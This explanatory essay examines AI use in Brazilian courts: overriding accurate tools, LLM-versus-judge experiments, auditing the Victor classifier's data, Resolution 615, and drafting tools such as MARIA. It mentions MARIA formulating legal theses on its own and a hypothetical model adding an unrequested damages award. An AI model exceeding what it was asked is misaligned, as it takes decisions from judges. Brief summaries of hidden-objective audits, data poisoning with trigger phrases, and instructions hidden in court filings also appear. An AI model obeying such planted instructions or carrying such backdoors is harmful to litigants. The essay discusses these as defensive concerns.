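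Aziz Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider harm to society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, and argues that people should instead have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, quotes Huq's view that the remedy for a machine's mistakes is to aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

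Huq uses Flint, Michigan, as an example of how preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018 the city stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and, under pressure from residents, went back to human judgment, which found bad pipes far less often. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, discuss the general tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms usually outperform them. People's preference for a human judge is therefore weak evidence that they would get a better decision from one.

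In cases with only two possible outcomes, a veto reduces errors only if judges overturn more wrong results than correct ones. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and a judge overrides it 50 times. If 10 of the overrides fix an error and 40 replace a correct result with a wrong one, the court ends up with 50 wrong rulings instead of 20.

Letting a judge reject a tool's outputs can reduce errors even when the tool is more accurate than the judge. A tool might get 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, while a judge working alone might get 100 wrong. If that judge overrode the tool 12 times, correcting 8 errors and introducing 4, the total would still fall from 20 to 16. This benefit depends on judges being able to tell which outputs are wrong, and research on people working with AI gives reason to doubt that they reliably can.

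### What happens when a model plays the judge

The best recent evidence on whether models are already more accurate than judges is mixed. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. A driver had seriously injured his passenger, and a court had already set her damages for pain and similar harm at $750,000. The only remaining question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap.

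In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires judges to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others it sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. The judges had 50 minutes. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each version and repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

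| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law, as the experiment defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' 52% probably makes them look wrong more often than they were. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, so some of the "errors" under it may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They chose Nebraska law 69% of the time, though it was correct only 54% of the time, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her damages.

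Wyoming's rule leaves no such room. The judges still chose the wrong state's law about 23% of the time, based on an average of Posner and Saran's figures for the four Wyoming versions. This number is rough because only a handful of judges saw each version, but it suggests that a good part of the gap is real. Newer models have since replaced the two that had perfect scores.

GPT-4.1 had the worst result in the table. It always chose the law of the state where the parties lived, wherever the court sat, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Sixty-one judges are unlikely to all make the same mistake, and when they disagree, the parties can point to the conflicting rulings. If every court in a country used one model and could not override it, the same mistake could enter thousands of judgments with no conflicting rulings to reveal it.

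The war crimes experiment found a similar difference between judges and machines. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 100 times, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. When the precedent supported a conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse after giving reasons for upholding, a slip that GPT-4o never made. GPT-4o behaved more like the 91 law students who had also taken part. So did the models in twelve of fourteen reruns, most of which used newer systems.

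Posner and Saran infer from GPT-4o's resemblance to students that it was the worse judge, since otherwise students would make better judges than professionals. This inference seems too quick, because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent to agreed facts and worse at the rest of the job. Both experiments supplied the facts, so neither tested whether a model can tell that a witness is lying or that a medical report is unreliable. The results are strong evidence that recent models can apply a clear rule to settled facts more consistently than hurried judges, but they provide little evidence about how models would perform in trials where the facts are disputed.

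### If the machine really is better

Suppose a court has a tool that is right more often than its judges in some class of cases. This weakens the argument from the right to be heard more than the others, because people challenge a result in large part to correct it. The argument still has some force in unusual cases. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a rule which works well on average may not suit a particular person, and that courts and others should ask how individualised the rule is, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would do. A tool could be right about 98% of claimants and still have no good basis for refusing someone with a disease that hardly appears in its training data. But this argument still depends on the tool making errors, even if they are less common.

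Even if the machine is accurate, the duty to give reasons still partly supports letting a judge reject its proposals. If reasons exist so that others can check a ruling, an accurate machine with a clear written explanation may serve as well as a judge. But if the losing party is also entitled to a person who vouches for the ruling, accuracy does not provide one. The argument from responsibility also holds in part, because an accurate machine makes fewer errors but someone should still answer for those it makes.

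Of the reasons to let judges reject a machine's proposals, judicial independence depends least on the machine making mistakes. Even if a tool is right in 99% of cases today, whoever controls its instructions could change the outcome of a whole class of cases tomorrow. Judges who can refuse its results are a check on that power, even if they seldom need to refuse.

Keeping humans in charge will deprive some people of pensions they should have had if judges spoil more of the machine's results than they fix. In a simple tax suit whose answer anyone can verify, it is hard to see why a judge should be able to overrule a better machine on a hunch. Posner and Saran suggest that AI could resolve low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results and keeping ultimate control.

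In other disputes, it is unclear what "more accurate" would mean. The experimenters could not agree on the right answer under South Dakota's standard, and standards such as good faith or the best interests of a child are at least as open to interpretation. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be quantified, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A tool that scored well on the measurable part of a custody case might be assessing something other than what the law requires a judge to decide.

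Huq accepts limits of this kind. Huq thinks the suitable cases are high-volume decisions with enough past data to support good predictions, such as welfare claims, bail and the predictive part of sentencing. Many matters that now go to a civil or criminal trial would not qualify. The most impressive figures are for bail. A study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Posner and Saran cite, estimated that using a predictive model in place of New York judges could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Yet Resolution 615 forbids courts to use predictions of reoffending as grounds for a ruling, even if the judge is free to ignore them. The CNJ and Huq therefore disagree about whether courts should use these predictions at all, as well as about who should make the final decision.

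Huq's argument and Brazil's ban are closer on the need to examine the tools themselves. People have to test Huq's well-calibrated machine across many cases and correct it, and the ban on unreviewable AI applies to training and development as well as use. To find out whether a tool refuses too many claims from rural applicants, for instance, someone has to compare thousands of its results.

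## How can people review training data and a model under development?

A court that builds its own classifier can review every training example and correct mistakes before a judge sees any output. Courts usually can't do this when they buy access to a commercial language model, so they have to review other things instead.

The best-documented court-built tool in Brazil is Victor, which the Supreme Federal Court and the University of Brasília began developing in 2017. Victor works on extraordinary appeals, which bring constitutional questions to the court. It sorts each appeal's pages by document type and suggests which of the court's numbered "themes", or constitutional questions of general importance, the appeal raises. Barroso and Mello (2025) explain in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* that appeals on a theme the court has already settled go back to the lower court. A party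 whose appeal gets the wrong theme could therefore lose the chance of a hearing.

Resolution 615 does not bind the Supreme Federal Court, although Barroso and Mello write that the court follows similar standards. (Barroso was president of both the court and the CNJ when the council approved the resolution.) If the resolution applied, Victor would probably count as low risk, because the annex puts tools that detect relevant precedents in that class as long as they do not replace human assessment.

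### Choosing and cleaning the documents

A reviewer can start with the list of files, which shows the courts, years and kinds of case they come from. Article 7 requires training data to be representative, meaning it adequately reflects the variety of situations in the courts. Under Article 26, the data should preferably come from public or government sources, but other sources are allowed where official data is insufficient or unsuitable. Somebody must also curate the data for quality. So if a reviewer finds hardly any petitions from people without lawyers, the remedy is to collect more.

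For high-risk tools, Article 13 also calls for "balanced" data when technically possible. Balance and representativeness can conflict. If 2% of health claims concern rare diseases, those claims make up only 2% of a representative dataset, which may be too few for the program to learn from. A court can add more of them to the training data, but it should then measure the overall error rate on a set of claims in their normal proportions.

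Victor's full research dataset contains 45,532 appeals and about 4.6 million pages, according to *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020). Many pages were scans with stamps, stains and handwriting, so software first had to turn the images into text. This step can fail more often for some types of document than for others. *Sequence-aware multimodal page classification of Brazilian legal documents* (Luz de Araujo, de Almeida and colleagues, 2022) later used both page images and text from a smaller version of the dataset. In its test set, about 8% of the page images had no text, but the figure was 31% among agravos, which ask the court to take an appeal that a lower court refused to send up.

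The scores for the text-reading program leave those pages out, so it could look accurate on agravos without being tested on nearly a third of their pages. A reviewer would discover this by comparing the images with the text, or just by counting the blanks for each type.

Under Article 7, courts must also anonymise data whenever possible, and always if it is confidential. A reviewer can search the cleaned text for names and taxpayer numbers, then read a random sample to find what the search missed. Victor's researchers replaced e-mail and web addresses with placeholders, but they do not mention removing the parties' names.

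Removing too much personal detail, such as claimants' ages and where they lived, prevents people from checking whether the tool treats elderly or rural claimants worse. A court could keep those details in a separate, restricted file and use them only for testing. The resolution gives little guidance on such choices, and Monteiro and Lins, in *Governança algorítmica no Judiciário*, criticise its provisions on curation and anonymisation as vague.

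### Labelling and splitting

A program trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the errors. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (Braz, da Silva and colleagues, 2018) reports that four specialist lawyers labelled 6,814 documents for an early version of Victor. For the larger dataset, experts on the court's staff labelled 628,820 documents as one of five types, such as judgments or appeal petitions, or as "other".

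A reviewer can compare each label with its document, correct it, or question the list of categories. Having two people label the same documents separately is a useful check, because frequent disagreement suggests that the categories are unclear. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give no figure for how often Victor's labellers agreed. They listed only the 28 most frequent themes and put all the rest into a single category.

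The team then splits the data. Victor's researchers used 70% of the appeals for training, 15% for choosing between versions of the program and 15% for the final test. They split the data by appeal rather than by page, which matters because pages from one file resemble each other. If half of a petition were in the training set and half in the test set, the program could score well by recognising the petition.

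A reviewer can check the data split by searching for case numbers that appear in more than one part, and can ask for a different split. Victor's split was random, with similar proportions of each theme in every part. For a tool that will sort next year's cases, it is better to train on older cases and test on the newest ones, because the law and the way lawyers write both change.

### How much a clean sample proves

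A reviewer cannot recheck all 628,820 labels, so they have to draw a sample. Suppose the reviewer checks 300 labels chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

But suppose that only six of the 300 labels were for urgent health claims, and all six were correct. Even if 39% of all labels for such claims were wrong, a random sample of six would contain no errors about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05. The sample is therefore almost no evidence about urgent health claims, even though it is good evidence about the labels as a whole.

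| Labels checked, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Rare cases need their own samples. If urgent claims make up 2% of the files, a reviewer would have to draw about 3,000 labels at random to get 60 from urgent claims. Drawing 60 directly from the urgent claims gives the same assurance about them with a fiftieth of the work.

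A reviewer who samples only the files labelled urgent will find ordinary claims wrongly labelled urgent, but will miss urgent claims labelled ordinary, which are the mistakes that hurt patients. To find those, the reviewer could search the files labelled ordinary for the names of medicines or words such as "surgery", and check a sample of the results.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer misses half of them, 300 apparently correct labels only show that the error rate is below about 2%. Hiding the existing label until the reviewer has chosen one should help, because people find it easy to agree with an answer already on the screen.

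The same arithmetic applies to a program's test results. In one comparison by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the test set contained only one appeal on theme 350, and the program got a perfect score on that theme. A program could miss up to 95% of such appeals and still plausibly get that one right. Themes with four or fewer test cases had scores ranging from 0 to 100, and the researchers warned that those scores were unreliable.

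### Measuring errors by type of case

An overall score can also hide errors in document types that the test set covers well. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used the F1 score. For orders, it combines the share of pages labelled as orders that are correct with the share of real orders that the program finds. If those shares are 80% and 50%, the F1 score is about 62 out of 100.

| Type of page | Pages in the test set | F1 score |
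|---|---|---|
| Other | 283,763 | 97.7 |
| Appeal petition | 15,129 | 74.4 |
| Agravo | 7,347 | 62.9 |
| Judgment | 3,627 | 77.8 |
| Appellate ruling under review | 659 | 75.0 |
| Court order | 490 | 62.6 |

These are the results of the best version on the larger labelled dataset. The simple average of the six types is 75, which is a much better guide to whether the tool is useful than the average weighted by number of pages, 95.4. Because 91% of the pages are "other", a program that gave every page that label would have a weighted average of 87 while finding none of the documents the court wanted.

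A reviewer can also see which wrong labels the program assigns. It labelled about 45% of the first pages of appeal petitions as "other", so a clerk who looked only in the petitions folder would miss many of them. This is worse than confusing a judgment with an order, because a clerk who opens the wrong document at least notices the mistake.

Fixing such errors takes some trial and error. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried an obvious remedy with their text classifier and gave more weight to mistakes on rare types during training, but the simple average on the data they used to choose between versions fell from 77 to 64.

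Much less accuracy data is available for the version the court uses. According to Depieri and Meier's *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, the court reported 94.13% accuracy in classifying documents in 2018. In June 2025, it told Coelho in a questionnaire response that Victor was around 90% accurate for the themes that arrive most often (*O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, 2025). The first figure is for document types and the second is for themes, so they do not show that Victor got worse. Neither shows how accurate Victor is on rare cases.

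### Approving a version and retraining

Someone then has to decide whether a version is good enough to use. They need to see its errors by type. For a high-risk tool, Article 13 also requires plain-language documentation of how the system works and the decisions made in building it. They can send the model back, restrict it to the types it handles well, or change the score at which it makes a suggestion. The researchers had Victor assign a theme when its score reached 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more relevant appeals but also produce more false matches.

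People can also refuse to release a model. The Supreme Federal Court's text generator, MARIA, included a function for drafting decisions. Barroso chose not to release that function while he was president of the court because he thought this use of AI was not yet mature enough and lacked a strict code of ethics.

The court told Coelho that Victor automatically stops suggesting themes that rarely come up. This seems sensible if staff know that a case without a suggestion may still involve a theme. Coelho objects that outsiders cannot tell which themes Victor has stopped suggesting. The court also said that legal specialists among its users curate the results, that it stores Victor's suggestions, and that its top administration can order the code opened for an audit. But it publishes no report on Victor's performance, on the grounds that Victor only makes suggestions, which staff check. A court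 under the resolution could not use that reason so easily, because Article 39 requires courts to publicise how their AI tools perform and the risk of errors.

Retraining repeats these steps with new examples. Case law changes, and a model trained on old appeals will not recognize new themes. Depieri and Meier cite a study reporting that Victor was trained on appeals from 2014 to 2017, and they found no public information on how the court has updated it since. A reviewer should run the old and new versions on the same test cases, because a new version can be better on average but worse for one type.

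People need the old data to compare versions of a model properly. Article 27 requires courts to prevent changes to the data before it is used in development, to log what happens to it, and to keep a copy of each dataset used to develop a significant version of a model. If the datasets are too large to keep for long, the court may plan to delete them, but it must keep each one for at least a year after it is replaced or becomes obsolete.

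A year is short compared with the average court case in Brazil, which Barroso and Mello say lasts four years. A party who discovers in 2029 that a tool misfiled their claim in 2026 may find that the training data has gone. For tools that directly affect people's cases, it would be safer to keep the data until most of those cases have ended, and the resolution allows this. The main argument against doing so is privacy. Article 31 recommends deleting non-anonymised personal data once training ends, subject to the minimum period in Article 27.

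### When the training data is secret

Many people in the courts cannot carry out these reviews. Depieri and Meier report that judges and staff who use generative AI mainly use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A Brazilian court did not choose the documents used to train those models, cannot check their labels and will not see the old datasets.

Article 1, paragraph 2, of the resolution requires audits and monitoring in proportion to a tool's impact but does not demand unrestricted access to source code, as long as there are ways to control how the tool uses data and makes automated decisions. The exemption for licensed code and databases in Article 23, item III, and the deletion of "the data used" from the review ban also suggest that full access is not required. Article 7 still requires training data to represent court cases. A general chatbot's data plainly does not, so the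 article presumably covers only data that a court or its contractor selects.

Four things remain open to review:

- **The court's own documents.** If a tool looks up precedents before it drafts, staff can check which ones it can reach and remove those that a higher court has overturned.
- **The instructions.** Staff can read and edit the standing text that tells the model what to do, such as an order to list every argument of the losing party.
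- **Test results.** The court can run the model on closed cases, compare its output with the file, and count errors by type of case as it would for a classifier.
- **The version.** Article 21 requires electronic case systems to display a list of the models in use and their versions.

The version matters because a supplier can replace a model without changing the name on the screen, and the court's test results then describe a model it no longer uses. Article 21 requires courts to review the list at least once a year, or whenever a model changes significantly. A court could make this easier by signing a contract that requires a fixed version and notice of any change, then repeating its tests before it switches.

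The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template for these summaries a "common minimal baseline". It covers the broad kinds of data, the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Brazilian courts can read the summaries too, and many of the same models are sold in Brazil.

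The duty began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when it began. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit the content itself, though fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue. A Brazilian court might be able to tell from a summary whether a company had collected much text from the courts' websites, but it could not tell whether the model had learned from a particular overturned ruling, or how many of its examples involved rural pensions.

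### Can testing replace looking at the data?

If a court cannot examine the training data, it can still test what the model does. It could run 500 pension claims through the model twice, changing only the claimant's town from a city to a village, and compare the proposed results. This would measure any harm directly, whereas a reviewer looking at the training data would have to guess how a shortage of rural claims might affect the results.

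Recent experiments give some support to this approach. Posner and Saran did not need to see any training data to discover in 2026 that GPT-4.1 chose the wrong state's law in every Wyoming run. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, went further and showed that inspecting data can fail. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy developed a liking for owls, although a person reading the numbers would have found nothing about birds. (The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting point.)

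In the Victor project, the court's experts knew the documents well but misjudged what a program could learn from them. They believed that pages in the "other" category were of little use for identifying themes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues trained one program with those pages and one without, and the weighted F1 score was 90.3 with them and 84.6 without.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model questions and read its answers, which is much the same position as a court using a commercial model. Because there were only four teams, and internals and data were supplied together, the experiment cannot show how much the data alone helped.

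Testing is weakest against a fault that appears only in response to a particular input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting about 250 malicious documents in the training data was enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever the input contained a certain phrase. A court's tests would almost certainly not include that phrase. A random sample of 300 training documents would also be very unlikely to include any of the 250 malicious ones among many millions.

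A court's test of a model can also be too easy if it uses published rulings, because the model may have been trained on them and may reproduce memorised outcomes. If the court cannot check the training data, it is safest to use cases it decided after the supplier stopped collecting text, or files that were never public and that the court has anonymised.

Testing can replace data inspection for common, well-defined tasks if the court tests each type of case separately and repeats the tests with every new version. It is a poor substitute when cases are rare, because the court may not have enough of them to test, or when the court needs to find out why a model fails. A court that built the tool and has the data has little excuse for not doing both, as the agravo pages without text illustrate.

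The resolution roughly follows this division by barring private and external language models from high-risk work, where an undetected fault would do the most damage. It is less clear about models that a court downloads and runs on its own servers. Such a model may no longer count as external. The court can review any training examples it adds, but often not the original training data.

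## How is human review built into the tools judges use?

A court that buys access to a language model must do most of its review case by case, after the model has produced an output. Four articles of Resolution 615 govern this stage. Articles 19 and 20 mainly set rules for people. They allow language models to assist judges but not to decide autonomously, and they require the judge to guide, interpret, verify and review the output. The judge remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it. Articles 32 and 34 set rules for the software, which must show judges and staff the basis for an output, require their supervision and let them change the result.

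Article 19 bans autonomous decisions by models that judges subscribe to privately, and Article 20 does the same for models that courts contract. Neither article clearly covers a free model that a court downloads and runs itself. This gap probably makes little difference, because under Article 33 a competent authority always makes the final decision.

To see how the duties work in an ordinary case, suppose a pensioner in Rio de Janeiro sues a bank. The bank deducts loan instalments from her pension, but she says she never took out the loan. She wants the contract annulled, her money back and compensation for distress. The bank files a contract that seems to have her signature on it.

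### The file goes in

Rio's state court has a drafting tool called ASSIS. According to *Brazil* (2026), a country profile from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, it uses models based on GPT-4 to draft decisions, judgments and reports, and judges can also ask it questions about the documents in the electronic case file.

Review starts with checking which documents the tool has processed, and a clerk will usually do this. If the bank's contract is a blurred scan that the software cannot turn into text, the summary may leave out the document the whole case depends on. STJ Logos, which the Superior Court of Justice launched in February 2025, automatically arranges each file by its main documents, so staff can at least see whether one is missing.

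The clerk also has to check whether the file is confidential. Article 19 bars private or external models from processing sealed documents, unless someone has anonymised them or the court has technical safeguards that effectively protect them. Stringari Hansen and Santos Filho explain in *A inteligência artificial generativa no Poder Judiciário* that the state court of Paraná chose Microsoft Copilot largely for this reason. The data stays in the court's private part of Microsoft's cloud and is not used to train outside models.

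Paraná's judges, staff and interns can use Copilot, in two versions that need different checks. One works much like ChatGPT, so users know what they have typed or pasted into it. The other can draw on all the files in a user's OneDrive and SharePoint folders. A clerk who asks that version about the pensioner's loan should check that the answer does not come from another pensioner's file.

Lawyers can also hide instructions to the AI in their filings, and the CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) proposes measures for courts to prevent, detect and respond to this.

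### A summary and some precedents

The tool now summarises the claim and the bank's defence. A reviewer can fairly easily check that each statement in the summary is true if the screen links it to a page of the file. Omissions are harder to find. If the summary leaves out the pensioner's argument that the bank paid the loan into an account she had never opened, only someone who has read her petition will notice.

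The Supreme Federal Court's MARIA reduces this difficulty for one type of case, the "reclamação", a complaint that another court or authority has disregarded the Supreme Federal Court's rulings or encroached on its powers. MARIA reads the initial petition and answers the set questions that guide the first study of such a case. Correio da Manhã's *MARIA* (2024), which reprints the court's account of the launch, traces the idea to Galileu, a tool of the regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul. A blank or vague answer to a set question is easier to notice than a gap in flowing prose, but the answers will leave out any argument the questions don't cover.

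Paraná has built a separate tool for precedents, JurisprudênciaGPT, which searches the court's own collection of more than 4.9 million case-law documents. It should invent fewer cases than a general chatbot, and a clerk can confirm in seconds that a ruling exists. It takes longer to check whether the ruling supports the point, or whether the tool has missed a better one for the other side.

### The draft appears

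ASSIS uses each judge's earlier decisions to match its drafts to that judge's writing style. This saves editing but could make review harder, because a judge may find it easy to agree with a paragraph written in their own style. The earlier decisions might also influence the substance of the draft. If the judge has mostly ruled for banks in loan cases, the draft could favor banks too, so the judge should be able to see which earlier decisions the tool used.

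Much more is known about how MARIA drafts. In *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Burgos (2026) interviewed one of its developers and tested its headnotes. A headnote is the official summary at the top of a ruling, and lawyers often cite it instead of the ruling.

MARIA sends the text to Gemini, Google's language model, with fixed instructions written by the court's technical staff. To produce a headnote, it uses only the reporting justice's written vote and some catalogue data about the case. Users cannot chat with MARIA, but they get a draft that they can edit inside the court's own case system. Reviewing the headnote is relatively simple because there is only one document to compare it with.

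The drafts are deliberately too long. The developer told Burgos that it was more efficient for reviewers to cut extra material than to add what was missing. This makes sense, because reviewers can often cut by reading the draft alone but have to return to the vote to add something. However, they also have to check every extra sentence.

Burgos had MARIA write headnotes for 17 constitutional cases and assessed them before anyone had corrected them. Only one contained an invented fact. MARIA's headnotes were about as faithful to the vote as the published ones, which people had written, and their recurring faults were mostly in how they expressed things. This is encouraging, but with only 17 headnotes, the true rate of invented facts could plausibly be as high as 25%.

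Two of the cases had identical votes, but MARIA wrote different headnotes for them. A reviewer who approves one draft therefore cannot assume the next will be as good, even when the input is the same.

The court's internal figures measure things such as response times, generation errors and text quality, but not whether the headnotes are legally adequate. When staff report a fault, the developers adjust MARIA's instructions. MARIA does not learn from staff edits, so a clerk who fixes a mistake without reporting it corrects only that headnote.

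### What users can see behind a draft

Under Article 32, the pensioner's judge must have access to the data behind the draft and to its "premises" and "method". The tool can easily provide the data by listing the documents it used. The premises could include the standing instructions, the judge's request and any assumptions in the draft, such as that the signature is genuine.

"Method" is more of a problem because, as Burgos notes, the reasoning of language models is neither transparent nor auditable. A judge can ask the model to explain its output, but the explanation may not reflect how the model produced it. In practice, access to the method can hardly mean more than access to the model's name and version, its instructions, and the steps the software followed, such as searching for precedents before drafting.

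Legal professionals cannot tell whether court systems meet some of the legal requirements without help from qualified IT specialists, according to an article in Computação Brasil (2026). The pensioner's judge can compare a draft with the file but has to rely on technical staff to know which model produced it.

### Signing and logging

A clerk edits the draft, and the judge reads it, changes it if necessary and signs it. If the judgment cites a precedent that does not exist, the judge is responsible under Article 19 or 20, whether a person or the AI added it.

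Under Article 19, when generative AI helps to write a judgment, the court's internal system must automatically record this for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Article 21 adds that the log must label such texts in an understandable way. ASSIS has audit trails, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

A log of this kind may record that AI helped draft the pensioner's judgment, but not whether anyone checked it. Article 13 requires a record of how much human supervision went into the results only for high-risk tools. For a low-risk drafting tool, a court would have to choose to store the first draft with the signed version. Even then, an unchanged draft could mean that nobody read it or that it was right.

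The log also doesn't record AI use outside the court's system, so a clerk can paste in text from a personal chatbot account without leaving an automatic trace. The CNJ allows private subscriptions only if the court offers no AI tool trained and customised for judicial work. It also requires judges to tell their court which private subscriptions they or their staff use, so the court depends on self-reporting to know about them.

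Logs would help inspectors investigate suspicious rulings. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, inspectors opened an investigation in 2025 into a judge whose output had reportedly jumped from about 80 decisions a month to 969 in August 2024. They found rulings without reasons, evidence left unanalysed and precedents that did not exist. The number of decisions was enough to raise suspicion, but a log could have shown which of the 969 came from an AI tool.

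### Where drafting turns into deciding

The annex to Resolution 615 labels the high-risk uses AR1 to AR5 and the low-risk uses BR1 to BR8. For drafting tools, the important boundary is between BR4, which covers supporting texts written on the judge's instructions, and AR4, which covers conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including how much compensation to award.

The annex applies to tools that perform the listed activities or support the user in performing them, so a tool that only suggests a conclusion to the judge still falls under AR4.

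A single judgment can contain work of both kinds. The pensioner's might divide like this:

| What the tool writes | Likely class |
|---|---|
| A summary of what each side claims | Low risk (BR1) |
| An opinion on whether the signature is genuine | High risk (AR2, weighing evidence) |
| An explanation of why the bank is liable, after the judge has decided that it is | Low risk (BR4) |
| A conclusion that the bank is liable, when the judge has not yet decided | High risk (AR4) |
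| A proposed sum for distress | High risk (AR4) |
| Corrections to grammar and layout | Low risk (BR5) |

A tool can move from one class to the other without anyone changing a setting. Suppose the judge tells it to draft a judgment that annuls the contract and orders the bank to repay the instalments, but does not mention distress. Judgments in such cases often award damages for distress, so the model adds a paragraph granting 5,000 reais. That paragraph decides a part of the claim the judge did not address, though the rest of the draft follows the judge's instructions.

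The consequences could be serious for a court that uses a commercial model, because Articles 19 and 20 bar private or external models from high-risk work. One stray paragraph presumably does not make a drafting tool high-risk, since the annex classifies tools by purpose and context. But if the tool regularly proposes sums that judges did not ask for, it is hard to argue that its purpose is only to draft. A sensible precaution would be to instruct the model to leave a blank wherever the judge has not decided something.

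BR5 blurs the boundary further by treating a preparatory task for high-risk work as low risk. A tool could list the evidence for and against the signature and leave the judge to weigh it. This is reasonable up to a point, but a tool that lists the bank's expert first and omits the pensioner's bank statements has already done some of the weighing. A court could also describe a great deal of analysis as preparation.

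Some tools are close to the boundary between summarising a case and ruling on it. STJ Logos helps to analyse whether appeals are admissible. The STJ's plans for 2023 and 2024 also included a project to predict the grounds on which a lower court had refused to send up an appeal, and whether the appellant had rebutted them, according to the law firm BMA. Finding the grounds is a kind of summary, but stating that the appellant left one unanswered is much closer to a ruling, because an appeal with that defect normally fails. The project's stated aim was to save time on documentation and analysis, which could apply to either task.

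The standard headnote has a place for the "thesis", the legal rule that the ruling establishes. One of Burgos's main findings is that MARIA formulates theses on its own. If the justice's vote contains no thesis and MARIA supplies one, it has gone beyond summarising. Later readers may treat that thesis as the court's own rule, so it deserves more of a reviewer's time than the rest of the headnote.

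### Whether the parties find out

The pensioner may never learn that AI helped to write her judgment. Articles 19 and 33 let the judge who signs it decide whether to mention the AI. Courts must clearly inform the public that they use AI in their services, but general notices on a website or in a guide can satisfy that duty.

This is hard to reconcile with the resolution's principle that people should be able to contest what an AI produces. She can still appeal against the judgment itself. Citing a false precedent or ignoring her point about the bank account would be a defect whether a person or an AI wrote it.

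But some complaints depend on knowing that the court used AI. She might argue that the judge never reviewed the draft, that an outside company's model valued her distress, or that the court sent her confidential records to that company. Without disclosure, she has no reason to look into these. The log does not help her much, because Article 19 keeps it in the court's internal system and gives the parties no right to see it. Article 12 gives the bar association, prosecutors and public defenders access to audit and monitoring reports, but these cover the tool rather than her case.

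The CNJ did not explain in the resolution why disclosure in the judgment is optional. Article 1 comes closest to giving a reason, providing that people should know about the use of AI, where applicable, without harm to the efficiency or credibility of judicial proceedings and decisions. The CNJ seems to have worried that a notice would lead losing parties to distrust sound judgments and to appeal about the software instead of the merits. A notice may also have seemed unnecessary because the judge is fully responsible for the judgment, just as judges do not disclose which assistant wrote the first draft.

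The concern about efficiency has some force. If AI soon plays a part in most judgments, even if only to correct grammar, the parties would learn almost nothing from a standard notice, which could still lead to appeals. The concern about credibility is weaker, because people may trust a court less if they find out later that it used AI than if it had told them from the start. Another disadvantage of leaving the choice to judges is that those who use AI most carelessly have the least reason to mention it.

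A party could instead have the right to see the log entry for their own case on request. This would give the pensioner the information she needs to decide whether she has a complaint, without putting a notice in every judgment. The resolution does not provide for this right, but Article 19 does not seem to prevent a court from offering it.

### When staff review first

A clerk or an intern may already have corrected a draft by the time the judge opens it. Miranda describes a project at the Supreme Federal Court in which standardised drafts pass through a chain of reviewers. This can catch more errors, but each reviewer may assume that someone else has checked the precedents. Editing also removes warning signs such as awkward phrases, so an invented case can look like the clerk's own research.

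The Blavatnik School of Government describes a 2024 case in which a judge signed a criminal judgment without knowing that a clerk had prepared it with ChatGPT. The judgment contained false facts and made-up case law, and a defendant was wrongly convicted as a result. A regional inspectorate closed the matter because it saw no disciplinary offence by the judge or the clerk. The CNJ then decided to investigate, and the outcome is confidential.

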